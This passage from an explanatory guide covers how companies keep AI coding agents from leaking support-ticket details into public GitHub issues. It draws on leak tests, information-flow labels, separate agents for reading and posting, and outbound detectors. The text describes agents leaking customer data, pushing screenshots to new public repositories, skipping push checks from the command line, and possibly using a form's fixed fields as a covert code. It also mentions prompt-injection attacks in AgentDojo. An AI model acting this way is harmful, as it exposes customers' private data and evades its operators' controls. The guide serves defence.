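A company that runs its own model can also train it. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, first tried a prompt that tells the model to label each personal detail necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate before answering. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. GPT-4 wrote about 700 examples for this, each with keywords that the answer should contain and keywords that it shouldn't. The score was

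share of required keywords present − share of forbidden keywords present,

or −1 if the answer was in the wrong format.

Suppose the issue about Pickering's export is checked for four required keywords and five forbidden ones. A perfect issue scores 1. An issue with all four required keywords and two forbidden ones scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. An empty issue scores 0, so the model can't get a good score by writing nothing. But including "a dental group in New Zealand" doesn't lower the score if the forbidden keywords are names and numbers.

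*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) based its training on people's judgements instead. The researchers paid 599 people to compare pairs of agents' messages, mark leaks and missing information, and explain their choices. During training, a model with access to these comments compared the new answers. Tamber and colleagues also trained the same small models with Lan and colleagues' keyword score, which reduced leaks too, but largely by making the models withhold information the task needed. For Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, training with the keyword score raised the share of messages with neither a leak nor an omission from 19.1% to 21.9%, while training with the human comments raised it to 32.6%.

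The table lists the main results. Each study used its own cases and its own measure of usefulness, so the rows show each method's effect but don't rank the methods.

| Method | Model | Leaks before | Leaks after | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of each flow (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | Helpfulness from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3 |
| Prompt to label each detail (Lan and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 25.3% | Helpfulness from 2.84 to 2.72 out of 3 |
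| Training with keywords (Lan and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 33.7% | Helpfulness from 1.99 to 2.08 out of 3 |
| Privacy prompt (Tamber and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | Messages with omissions from 18.3% to 17.5% |
| Privacy prompt (Tamber and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | Messages with omissions from 10.8% to 16.5% |
| Training with human comments (Tamber and colleagues) | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1% | 28.6% | Messages with omissions from 53.4% to 51.2% |

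Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which models had leaked, so their leak rates are higher than a company would see on ordinary tickets. GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, still leaked in about one case in seven when given a privacy prompt. In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models on preferred and rejected answers and report leak rates up to 12.32% lower with similar helpfulness. Tamber and colleagues couldn't compare that method with their own because Cheng and colleagues had released neither the trained models nor the preference data.

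Most companies rent their models and can't retrain them. They would probably gain more from choosing a better model than from training a small one, since GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt avoided both leaks and omissions in 63.2% of cases, about twice the rate of the trained Nemotron. They can also instruct the agent to check each detail and list what it leaves out of the public issue. The agent has to keep that list in the private ticket, because it would leak those details if it ended up in the pull request.

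### Setting up the test

None of these studies covers a particular company's agent, tickets and tools. In their test of cooperative agents, Goel and Gurevych found that 12 of 15 leaked in more than half of the scenarios. They recommend testing agents for disclosure before deployment.

The tester writes invented tickets that resemble real ones in length, tone and untidiness. Each contains several markers, such as a customer's name, an account number and an unusual phrase in the complaint. The markers should look ordinary, because an agent may behave differently if the customer is called "Test Company 7". Each ticket should have its own markers, so that if one from ticket 12 appears in the issue for ticket 80, the tester can tell that it leaked through the agent's memory. The tester should also check that no real firm has any of the invented customer names.

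Some tickets need to be difficult. In one, the private value causes the fault, as O'Hanlon's surname did. In another, the version number is missing and the agent can find it only in a customer record full of other markers. *CI-Work* (2026), a test for agents in companies, criticises earlier tests for examining one flow of information at a time, although a workplace search returns essential and sensitive entries together. The markers should therefore also appear in the chat threads, custom fields and screenshots that the agent can reach.

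The agent should have the same model, instructions, connectors and permissions as in real work, but it should work on copies of the systems that contain only invented records, so nothing private can leak. Wang and colleagues found a higher leak rate with live tools, which is a good reason to avoid a simplified setup. The agent posts to a public repository created for the test, so that it encounters the same settings and issue form as usual. The tester also has to look for posts elsewhere, including in new repositories under the test account.

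### Scoring leaks and usefulness

A text search finds exact copies of the markers. It should cover titles, comments, commit messages, branch names and test files, and a person has to check the images. A judge model looks for paraphrases by comparing each post with the list of private facts in the ticket, a method Zharmagambetov and colleagues used in AGENTDAM.

A post can identify the customer without stating any fact on the list. *InferPriv* (2026) measures this by having a separate model read only the agent's reply and guess the private attribute. According to the paper, counting only explicit leaks can substantially understate the risk. For support tickets, the tester could give the model a post and short profiles of ten invented customers who use the faulty feature, then ask which of them reported the fault. Over 300 posts, random guessing would be right about 30 times. If the model is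 right 45 times, the posts probably contain clues to the customers' identities.

The tester should score the usefulness of each issue separately from leaks. For each ticket, the tester lists the facts that the issue must contain. A programmer, or another agent without access to the ticket, then tries to reproduce the fault from the issue alone. The most informative figure is the share of runs that produce a usable issue with no leak. The tester should report runs in which the agent posts nothing as a separate figure, since asking for help is correct for some tickets and a failure for others.

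### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent completes 300 runs without a leak. Its true leak rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If no test run leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, or 1% for 300 runs. At 1,000 posts a month, the company therefore can't rule out about 10 leaks a month. To bring the bound down to one leak a month, it would need about 3,000 runs without a leak. If one of the 300 runs does leak, the bound rises to about 1.6%, or 16 leaks a month.

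The calculation fails if the runs aren't independent. Running ten tickets 30 times each also gives 300 runs, but an agent may handle a given ticket the same way every time. In the worst case, the tester has only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%. It's better to use 300 different tickets and clear the agent's memory between runs. A separate test should leave the memory on, as it is in real sessions. The bound also applies only to tickets like those in the test, so it doesn't cover tickets with screenshots if none of the test tickets had one.

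### When the judge is wrong

Tamber and colleagues had four models from Google and OpenAI judge the same messages and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Average agreement on leaks was 0.47, and it rose to 0.71 when the judges could read people's comments on two other messages for the same scenario. A company can do the same by writing a good issue and a leaking one for each kind of ticket, explaining the difference, and giving the judge both issues and the explanation. Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, since two of the paid annotators agreed on whether a message leaked only 78.4% of the time.

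If the judge misses leaks, the upper bound will be too low. The tester can estimate how many it misses by giving it posts with planted leaks. If the judge finds 80% of them and then flags nothing in 300 real test posts, the bound is about 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%, which means roughly 12 leaks a month instead of 10. False alarms are easier to handle because a person can read the flagged posts. Issues are short, so someone could read all 300 in about a day, which is probably worth doing for a first test.

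### When to repeat the test

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt or adds a connector, and also at regular intervals if the agent's maker can change the model without notice. A new model may leak on different tickets from the old one, as the AGENTDAM results suggested. A change to the prompt can have side effects, as when Claude Opus 4.7 leaked less with the privacy prompt but omitted more. A new connector gives the agent more private text to sort through. In Wang and colleagues' tests with two agents and their check in place, the leak rate was 6.7% with two connected tools and 16.7% in a small set of cases with three.

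Each repeat of the test needs both new tickets and the ones that caused leaks before. The old tickets show whether a repair still works, but they can't provide a fair leak rate because the company has usually adjusted its instruction to fix exactly those cases. Old test issues are also public, so an agent that searches the web might find them. The upper bound should be calculated only from the results on new tickets.

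## Separating access to private reports from permission to post publicly

An agent that has passed 300 tests can still leak on the next ticket, because it has both the customer's details and permission to post. A company can take away either one. An agent that never received Niamh O'Hanlon's name can't copy it into an issue, and an agent that has read Pickering's ticket can't publish it without credentials for a public repository. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on limiting what agents may do, treats these as separate decisions, since permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Deliberate attacks are another reason to separate them. Researchers have shown that outsiders can induce an agent with both kinds of access to publish private content, as The Next Web reported.

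The separation also has to cover the software around the agent. Copilot's Jira integration adds the captured ticket to the pull request no matter how carefully the agent words its own description, so a company has to check every path from the ticket to a public page, including scripts and integrations.

### Four designs

| Design | Protection | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised copy: the agent reads a version of the ticket without the private details | Details that the filter removes can't reach a post | Building and checking the filter, and some lost clues | The filter misses a detail, or the agent finds the original |
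| Two agents: one reads the ticket and fills in a form, the other sees only the form and posts | The customer's own words don't reach the agent that posts | Designing the form and keeping it current | A free-text field lets private details through |
| Private drafts: the agent writes in the private tracker, and a person or another program publishes | No text becomes public without a second step | Reviewers' time and some delay | The reviewer approves a leak |
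| Limited credentials: the agent can write only to named repositories | The agent can't post to the wrong repository or a new one | Separate credentials for each agent | A named repository is public, or the agent finds another login |

The designs work at different points, so a company can combine them. Limited credentials are the easiest to set up, and they make the other designs more reliable. For example, if the agent that reads tickets can write only to private repositories, it can't skip the private draft and post a public issue.

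Private drafts need the least new software, but the review work grows with the number of posts. At two minutes each, 1,000 posts a month take about 33 hours. Drafts must also be stored where outsiders can't open them, which rules out draft pull requests in a public repository.

### Sanitising what the agent reads

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, built a filter for agents that operate websites and other software. It runs on the user's own machine and removes private material before the page goes to the remote server that runs the agent. A small model gives each element of the page two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. A fixed rule then decides what happens to the element:

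- If necessity is below 1, remove it.
- If necessity is at least 1 and sensitivity is at least 5, replace the sensitive part with a placeholder.
- Otherwise, keep it.

Yu and colleagues tested the filter on 662 pairs of a page and a task, using shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages to which they had added private material such as login codes. The filter kept 94.9% of the elements that the task needed. It left exposed 10.1% of the sensitive material that the task didn't need, weighted by sensitivity and length. When they prompted general language models to produce the same two scores, between 19.4% and 31.2% of that material stayed exposed, and the largest model left the most.

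These results don't give a leak rate for tickets, because a web page has separate elements that a filter can drop whole, while Pickering put the patient's name, her treatment and the fault in one sentence. Under the filter's rule, O'Hanlon's surname is both necessary and sensitive, so a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" would replace it. That would remove the apostrophe, and the agent would then find that the export works. Yu and colleagues mention replacements that preserve the format of the original, such as "O'Example" would be here. Since nobody knows at this stage which feature of the name matters, the filter should preserve its length, punctuation and unusual characters where it can.

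The agent must also have no access to the original ticket. If its help-desk connector can still search all tickets, the agent may open SUP-2291 to find a version number that the filter removed by mistake.

### Two agents and a form

In the two-agent design, the reading agent has access to tickets but can't post. It tries to reproduce the fault privately and fills in a form with the technical facts. The posting agent has access to the public repository and receives only the form. For Pickering's ticket, the form might look like this:

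| Field | What the reading agent may enter | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version that fails | A released version | 8.4 |
| Last version that works | A released version, or "unknown" | 8.3 |
| Feature | An item from the software's menus | Contact export |
| Part of the record | A field name from the software | Surname |
| What triggers the fault | A choice from a list | Straight apostrophe |
| Error | The number of a message in the program's code | The number for "unexpected text after closing quote" |

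The error field contains a number because error messages often quote the data that caused them. If the export had stopped with "unexpected text after Niamh O'", copying the message would have sent part of the patient's name to the posting agent.

The posting agent then adds a contact called O'Example, runs the export and bases the issue on what happens. The test also checks the form, since the reading agent may have chosen the wrong trigger. If the export works, the posting agent sends the form back and publishes nothing.

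Some faults won't fit the lists, so people will soon want to add a "Notes" field, which would undo much of the protection. The reading agent might use it to explain that a dental group needs the export for its insurer by the 30th, and the posting agent would then have private information and permission to post in the same session. Limiting the field's length doesn't help much, because "Southlight Dental, account 58213" is only 32 characters long.

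*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that ranks answers by how much information they can hold. A yes-or-no answer holds one bit, a choice from 16 options holds four, and free text has no fixed limit. A company can therefore let short, fixed answers pass to a less restricted place while holding back free text. If its form needs notes, they should stay in the private ticket, or a person should review any post that draws on them.

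Fixed lists reduce the risk but don't remove it. A form with 16 versions, 64 features, 16 triggers and 8 types of failure has 131,072 possible combinations, so a reading agent could use it as a code, with a different combination for each of the maker's 4,000 customers. Even if the agent doesn't do this, the entry for version 7.1 identifies Southlight if no other customer still runs that version.

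### Blocking posts with labels

Information-flow control enforces the separation with ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. The company labels every place the agent can read from or write to. Public repositories and published manuals are "public". Private code, engineering notes and staff chat are "internal". Support tickets and customer records are "customer-confidential", the strictest of the three.

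A session starts as public and takes the strictest label of anything it has read. Before each write, software outside the model compares the session's label with the destination's. If public counts as 0, internal as 1 and customer-confidential as 2, the rule is:

session label = the highest label read so far

allow the write only if destination label ≥ session label

Suppose one agent handles Pickering's ticket from start to finish.

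| What the agent does | Session label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the public code for the export | Public | Allowed |
| Reads an engineering note about file formats | Internal | Allowed |
| Reads SUP-2291 | Customer-confidential | Allowed |
| Adds its findings to SUP-2291 | Customer-confidential | Allowed |
| Tries to open a public issue | Customer-confidential | Blocked |

The software blocks the issue even if it mentions only O'Example, because the rule depends on what the session has read and ignores what the agent wrote. It therefore blocks harmless issues as well as paraphrases of private reports. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves that no sequence of further reads can clear this kind of block, since each read leaves the session's label unchanged or makes it stricter.

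The issue can still become public if someone authorized to release it approves. The agent saves its draft in SUP-2291, and the software shows Ines Varga, a support lead, the exact text, the repository and the ticket it came from. If she approves, the software posts that text to that repository once. If the agent changes a word or chooses another repository, it needs a new approval. In the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, an approval likewise covers one exact action and leaves the session's label unchanged. *Agent libOS* (2026) also ties the approval to particular versions of the source material, so an approval given before Pickering added to her ticket would no longer be valid.

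Varga could save time by declaring the whole ticket public, but that would also release details of O'Hanlon's dental treatment. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) rejected a similar shortcut for their system, Prudentia. A user can vouch for a whole email as trustworthy, so an agent can carry out ten tasks listed in it after one approval instead of ten. But a user can't lift the confidentiality of a whole document, because whether it is right to reveal private information depends on the situation.

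Approving every post separately takes a lot of work, since the repair also needs a public pull request, commit message and code. The company can avoid most of these approvals by ending the session after Varga approves the issue. A new session, with no access to the ticket and no memory of the old session, then reads public issue 812 and makes the repair. Because the new session has read only public material, the software lets it publish the pull request, commit message and code without another approval.

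### Details that the simple rule misses

Three labels don't prevent one customer's information from reaching another. An agent that had read Reuter's ticket could mention Hollins Freight in a reply to Pickering, because both tickets are customer-confidential. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list who may read each item. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. With these labels, an agent that had read both tickets could write only to places where every reader may see both, so it couldn't reply to either customer.

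A single tool can also read and publish in one step, such as a tool called "create issue from ticket". If the software checks only the session's current label, a session that hasn't read anything private is allowed to use the tool, and the ticket becomes public before the label changes. To prevent this, Kravchenko and colleagues add the label of whatever the tool will read to the session's label before they check the destination. A copying script like the one marcusquinn found would need the same check.

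Labels have to stay correct when information is copied or made public. A private repository needs a new label if the company makes it public, and notes that an agent saves while reading a ticket need labels too. A company could handle these cases with separate rules for each tool, but *SPA* (2026) warns that the protection then depends on every rule being correct and complete.

Even correct labels don't cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's behaviour. Costa and colleagues say their system controls direct flows of data but not these indirect ones. For example, the time an issue appears could still point to Pickering.

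### What the tests show

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office software, travel booking, banking and Slack, with planted attacks that try to misdirect the agent. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES, but the two differed in how much work they could still do when nobody attacked them.

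| Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by storing restricted material where the model that plans the work can't read it. The planning model receives a name for the text, such as "email 1", and can pass that name to a tool without reading the text. The text keeps its own label, so the software can still stop the tool from sending it to the wrong place. If the planning model reads the text, its session takes on the stricter label. A separate model with no tools can also answer questions about the text, an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger OpenAI model, so the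 GPT-4o figures probably overstate how many tasks would be lost with current models.

These tests measured deliberate attacks, and rules that stop attacks may still allow accidental leaks. Under the rules that Kolluri and colleagues describe, an agent may send data out if every recipient is allowed to read it, or if the decision to send it came from trusted material alone. The second condition rests on the assumption that a trusted decision is intentional. If the company treats its customers' tickets as trusted, an agent could paste Pickering's complaint into a public issue without breaking the rules. To prevent accidental leaks, a company has to check every time that all recipients are allowed to read the data.

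Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. One model writes a short program listing the steps, based only on the user's request, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each piece of data came from. The program can't change in response to that data. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while remaining useful, but only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. All 60 of AgentDyn's own tasks do, including 20 on managing GitHub repositories. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, while three of those models completed between 52% and 60% without protection.

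CaMeL may still be useful for tickets despite its result of zero, which is expected when a fixed plan is used on tasks that need a changing one. An agent can plan in advance to read a ticket, fill in the form and open the issue, but it can't plan all of its debugging that way because it needs the result of one failed test to choose what to try next. CaMeL would therefore suit reporting better than debugging. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that someone must first document the format of every tool's output, because the model writes its program before receiving any.

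Prudentia, a later system, needs fewer human approvals than FIDES. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it needed 19.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, against 36.8 for FIDES, though it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). It reduces approvals by telling the agent about the labels and rules, so that the agent can plan around them. On 48 simulated GitLab tests it needed no approvals, but the agent only had to comment or vote on a post and could do so without reading any restricted text. An agent that turns tickets into issues has to read the tickets, so it would need approvals or a form.

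The closest evidence on privacy comes from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), which put label checks between an agent and its tools. With these checks, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked, and the usefulness score was 72.4%, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The remaining leaks are a reason to keep checking the text itself as well.

### What GitHub's controls do

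GitHub lets a company issue a credential that works only for selected repositories and only for certain actions, such as reading code or writing issues. The agent that reads tickets should have a credential that can't write to any public repository. The older "classic" personal access token is a poor choice for an agent because it works for every repository its owner can use. Permission to write issues in a public repository doesn't restrict what the issues contain. If an agent with that permission can also read tickets, limiting it to one repository keeps it from posting in the wrong one, but it can still copy private details into the issues it writes there.

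GitHub Agentic Workflows run an AI agent inside GitHub's automation service, normally with read-only access. To publish something, the agent submits a request, and a separate job with write access carries it out if the workflow's author has allowed that type of output. For example, the author can allow one new issue per run and no comments. This limits the kind and number of posts, but an allowed issue can still contain a customer's name. The company could add a reviewer or a check before the job posts anything.

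GitHub acknowledges that Copilot cloud agent could leak sensitive information by accident, and names restricted internet access as the protection. GitHub's *Application card* says the firewall that restricts this access is on by default and stops connections to unauthorised hosts. The firewall can stop the agent from sending a ticket to an unknown website, but it doesn't by itself stop the agent from putting the ticket in an issue or pull request that it has permission to write, because that text goes to GitHub, where the agent is supposed to work. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) similarly notes that if a system permits outgoing email, sensitive data can leave in a plausible message.

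A firewall that checks only hostnames also can't tell a private repository from a public one, since both are on GitHub. Software that inspects each request could tell them apart and block any request that would create or write to a public repository.

GitHub also lets Copilot cloud agent push code to only one branch and doesn't let it run Git commands directly. These limits should prevent it from pushing screenshots to a new repository, as the agents in Glow's report did. A company chooses which tools the agent may use in its automations, which start without a person's request. An automation that sorts support reports can do without any tool that opens public issues. GitHub puts a link to the agent's session log in each commit message. The log may contain the ticket, so someone should try the link while signed out of GitHub to check whether the public can read it.

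These limits don't apply to a different agent on an employee's laptop, which often uses the employee's own GitHub login and can do whatever the employee can, including creating a public repository. An organisation's owners can stop members from creating public repositories in the organisation, but not in their personal accounts, where most of the leaks in Glow's report occurred. GitHub's command-line agent asks for the employee's approval before it runs a command. But people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading them, a problem Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue.

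It is safer to run agents that read tickets on a separate machine or system account, with their own limited credential and no access to the employee's login. GitHub also offers companies centrally managed accounts that can't publish anything publicly. A company that develops in the open would still need other accounts for its public work, but it could prevent any agent that reads tickets from using them.

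Zhou and Zhang recommend testing what an agent can still do as well as what it does. To test this separation, the tester uses the ticket-reading agent's credentials to try to open an issue in a public test repository, comment on a pull request there, push a commit and create a new public repository. All four attempts should fail. The tester then repeats them from the agent's own command line, where a forgotten login might still work. Unlike measuring a leak rate, this test doesn't need hundreds of runs, but its result holds only until someone changes a permission, adds a connector or makes a repository public.

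## Checking text before it is posted

Limiting an agent's credentials controls where it can post but not what it writes, so the company also needs an outbound check that inspects the text before anyone outside can read it.

### When a post becomes public

Programmers usually catch mistakes in code review, when colleagues read a pull request and ask for changes before someone merges it. This works for code because a faulty change does little harm until the merge.

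Pull request review comes too late to keep text about a customer private, because anyone can read a pull request in a public repository as soon as the agent opens it, even as a draft. If a reviewer notices "Southlight Dental" in the description an hour later, the company already has to deal with a leak. Commit messages and branch names become visible even earlier, when the agent pushes its work (uploads it to GitHub). Issues and comments have no review stage.

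### Where to put the check

Git can run a checking program on the agent's machine before each push, but an agent with a command line can tell Git to skip it. A check on the receiving server is harder to avoid. GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file* describes rules that reject a push if a file has a forbidden name or contains a credential. If a company sets a file-name rule for a group of projects, the rule covers only projects created afterwards, so the company has to add it to the older ones separately. Checks on pushes also don't cover issues or pull-request descriptions, because the agent sends those to the website separately from the code.

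The software that runs the agent can cover those by inspecting the text whenever the agent calls a tool such as "create issue". *Hardening x402* (2026) places a filter at this point to remove personal details from payment requests before an agent sends them. But such a filter checks only what passes through the tool, and an agent may post from the command line instead. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that highlights credentials while a person writes an issue, so that they aren't leaked. Most coding agents never open the web page where issues are written, but IssueGuard also works with GitHub's and GitLab's command-line programs.

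The most reliable place to check text is a gateway, a server that stands between the agent and GitHub and holds the only credential for public repositories. Whichever tool the agent uses, it has to post through the gateway. The gateway can hold back an issue, a comment or a push until the checks finish, and it can look up whether the repository is public at that moment. It takes more work to build, because it has to handle every kind of request that can publish text and reject any it doesn't recognise. It also can't stop an agent on a laptop from posting with an employee's own login.

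### What GitHub's secret scanning covers

GitHub already scans public text for secrets. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning*, the service covers issue descriptions and comments, the titles, descriptions and comments of pull requests, and a repository's entire Git history. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, says in its training material that scanning is on by default for all public repositories.

The service looks for credentials, such as passwords and keys. When GitHub (2024) extended it to all these places, it said the scan covered more than 200 token formats and had found over 100,000 secrets outside code that year. GitHub doesn't list customers' names, phone numbers or complaints among the things the service looks for, so it probably wouldn't send a company an alert about Southlight Dental.

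The alerts also come after publication. GitHub (2023) describes them as covering secrets "exposed in a pull request's title, description, or comments". The company can still cancel a leaked key, but the alert comes too late to help O'Hanlon.

### How scanners that look for a format fail

The security company Apiiro tested two popular secret scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, on settings files that Claude Code writes. When a developer approves a command and selects "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command in this file, including any password in it. In a report that GitLab dates to early November 2026, Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file on GitHub, 1,122 of which contained at least one real secret. According to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Gitleaks flagged 564 of the files with secrets, TruffleHog flagged 643, and neither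 flagged the other 215.

Gitleaks caught half of the files and TruffleHog 57%, while the two together caught 81%. Together they missed slightly fewer files than the roughly 238 expected if their misses were unrelated. Apiiro, which sells security software, didn't test whether the credentials still worked, though one organisation confirmed that its key had been live.

Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* quotes Apiiro's explanation that scanners look for a service's fixed prefix or a long random string, whereas a password typed into a database command is "an ordinary word in an ordinary command line". The study covers only credentials, so its percentages don't apply to customers' details such as names, which are even harder for such a scanner to detect.

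Rahman and colleagues report much better results for the same tools on text from GitHub issues. TruffleHog found 94% of the secrets and Gitleaks 90%, although only about half of their alerts were correct. The way the test set was built probably explains much of the difference. Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, searched public issues with 761 patterns and labelled the 54,148 matching strings by hand. The test set therefore left out any password that matched no pattern, and missing such a password could not lower a scanner's score. A company will make the same mistake if it tests its own check only on leaks that an earlier version found.

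### Detectors for customers' details

The simplest detector is a pattern, such as "some letters, an @ sign and a domain name". *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) ran an improved set of patterns over a large collection of text and had people check a sample of the matches. It estimated that 77% of the apparent email addresses were real, but only 22% of the apparent phone numbers were.

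Account numbers are harder to detect, because "58213" could also be a line number or a network port. The maker of the booking software could look up each five-digit number in its customer database. But if its 4,000 customers have numbers between 10000 and 99999, about 4% of random numbers in that range would match a customer by chance. A prefix, as in "ACC-58213", would make account numbers as easy to detect as many keys, if customers and agents copy the prefix too.

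Named-entity recognition software marks the names of people, firms and places, partly by looking at the surrounding words. It can find "Niamh O'Hanlon" in a sentence but may miss the surname in a test called "ohanlon_southlight". Developers' text also contains many words that look like people's names but aren't, such as Jenkins and Travis, which are programs for building software. *Hardening x402* reports 21 false alarms for people's names, caused by generic nouns, service names and identifiers.

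Firms' names are even harder to detect. In *PIIBench* (2026), Microsoft's open-source detector Presidio scored zero on 207 organisation names. That score may not reflect what Presidio can do when configured well, because its standard settings may not look for organisations and every system did badly on the benchmark. Anyone who plans to use Presidio to catch customers' names should still test it on some first.

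Unlike makers of general tools, the company knows who its customers are, so the gateway can search each post for every customer's name, web domain and account number, and for the contacts on file. This search finds "Southlight Dental" regardless of the wording around it. It misses misspellings and nicknames unless someone adds them, and it misses O'Hanlon, who is a patient of the customer and isn't on the list. Customer names that are also ordinary words, like Shell or Target, would trigger false alarms in many issues, so they need a second clue, such as a matching account number. The list must stay in the gateway, because an agent that could read it could also leak the 4,000 names on it.

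Comparing the draft with the source ticket can catch O'Hanlon. The gateway keeps a copy of each ticket and chat thread that the agent read during the session, then looks for any run of, say, five words that also appears in the draft. Pickering's "your testers are asleep" is four words, so the gateway would catch it only if the agent also copied a neighbouring word. Requiring fewer matching words catches more quotations but also more harmless phrases. Even a five-word match can be harmless, as with the error message "unexpected text after closing quote", which belongs in the issue. The gateway can ignore that message because the same words appear in the program's public code.

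The gateway can also flag single words and numbers that appear in both the ticket and the draft but not in the public code, the manual or a dictionary. "O'Hanlon", "Southlight" and "58213" would be flagged, while "export" and "8.4" would not. This check can't detect a paraphrase, and it misses names the agent remembers from an earlier session if the gateway no longer holds that session's tickets. Nobody seems to have published accuracy figures for support tickets, but the check would be easy to try on past issues.

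A language model used as a judge can check meaning as well as wording. Given both the ticket and the draft, it may detect that "a dental group in New Zealand" describes Southlight, or that "the customer questioned our testing" restates an insult. It can also let harmless details through, which saves a person's time. But its answers vary between runs and models, and it needs instructions about what the company considers private. In AGENTDAM, a model used as an after-the-fact filter on GPT-4o's posts removed more than half of the leaks but missed many others.

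Text-recognition software can extract the words from an image so that the other detectors can check them. It can fail on small or blurred type, and it won't help with a customer's logo or a face. The gateway also has to fetch the image, because a pull request usually contains only a link to it. In the cases Glow described, the images were in a separate repository, so checking only the pull request's text would have found nothing. A simpler rule is to let agents publish screenshots only from a test installation with invented records.

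The table shows what each detector should do with typical leaks, judging from how it works. It isn't the result of a test.

| Leak | Patterns | Name recognition | Customer list | Comparison with ticket | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering's email address | Caught | Not its job | Caught if on file | Caught | Probably caught |
| "Account 58213" | Caught, with many false alarms | Missed | Caught | Caught | Probably caught |
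| "Southlight Dental" | Missed | Sometimes caught | Caught | Caught | Probably caught |
| "Niamh O'Hanlon" | Missed | Usually caught | Missed | Caught | Probably caught |
| A test named "ohanlon_southlight" | Missed | Probably missed | Caught if it splits the name at the underscore | Caught if it splits the name at the underscore | Perhaps |
| "I'm starting to think your testers are asleep" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Probably caught |
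| "A dental group in New Zealand" | Missed | Flags only "New Zealand" | Missed | Missed | Perhaps |
| Screenshot of the patient list | Missed without text recognition | Missed without text recognition | Missed even with it, unless a customer's name is visible | Missed unless the ticket includes the same names | Depends on whether the model can read images |

The customer-list check and the comparison with the ticket cover most of the rows, and both are ordinary text searches that a programmer could write in a few days. But only the judge could detect that a customer's trade reveals who the customer is, which is another reason to write the issue from a test with invented data.

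### How accurate the available tools are

Tests measure a detector's recall, the share of private items it finds, and its precision, the share of its alerts that are right. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high.

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports the closest test to support tickets, which compared several detectors on 846 invented customer-support messages in English. The model of the same name, an open model that a company can run on its own machines, did best with an F1 of 0.60. Presidio scored 0.43. GPT-4o scored 0.42 at listing every private item word for word, which is a different task from judging whether a whole post is safe.

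OpenAI's filter was weakest on people's names and postal addresses, which a company can't find by pattern matching. Its F1 on these messages was 0.39 for names and 0.30 for postal addresses, compared with 0.98 for email addresses, 0.92 for phone numbers and 0.86 for account numbers.

Results for the same filter differ widely between tests. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), a paper about a rival detector, includes the least favourable ones.

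| Test of OpenAI Privacy Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on a benchmark whose labels it had corrected | 97% | 98% |
| Uppala, customer-support messages | 46% | 84% |
| Uppala, legal and medical text | 31–32% | 81–82% |
| *GLiNER2-PII*, legal and medical text | 25–27% | 64–67% |

OpenAI's own figures suggest that about one alert in thirty would be false, but more than half of the alerts on Uppala's support messages were. These scores may understate how well the detector would work as an outbound check, because Uppala counted an item as found only if the detector marked its exact beginning and end. A gateway that detects "Niamh" but misses "O'Hanlon" would still be right to hold the post.

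*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) ran the filter on 100 short examples and found that dates caused 44.5% of its false alarms. Issues are full of release dates and log entries, so a company would probably want to turn off date detection and accept that the insurer's deadline may get through.

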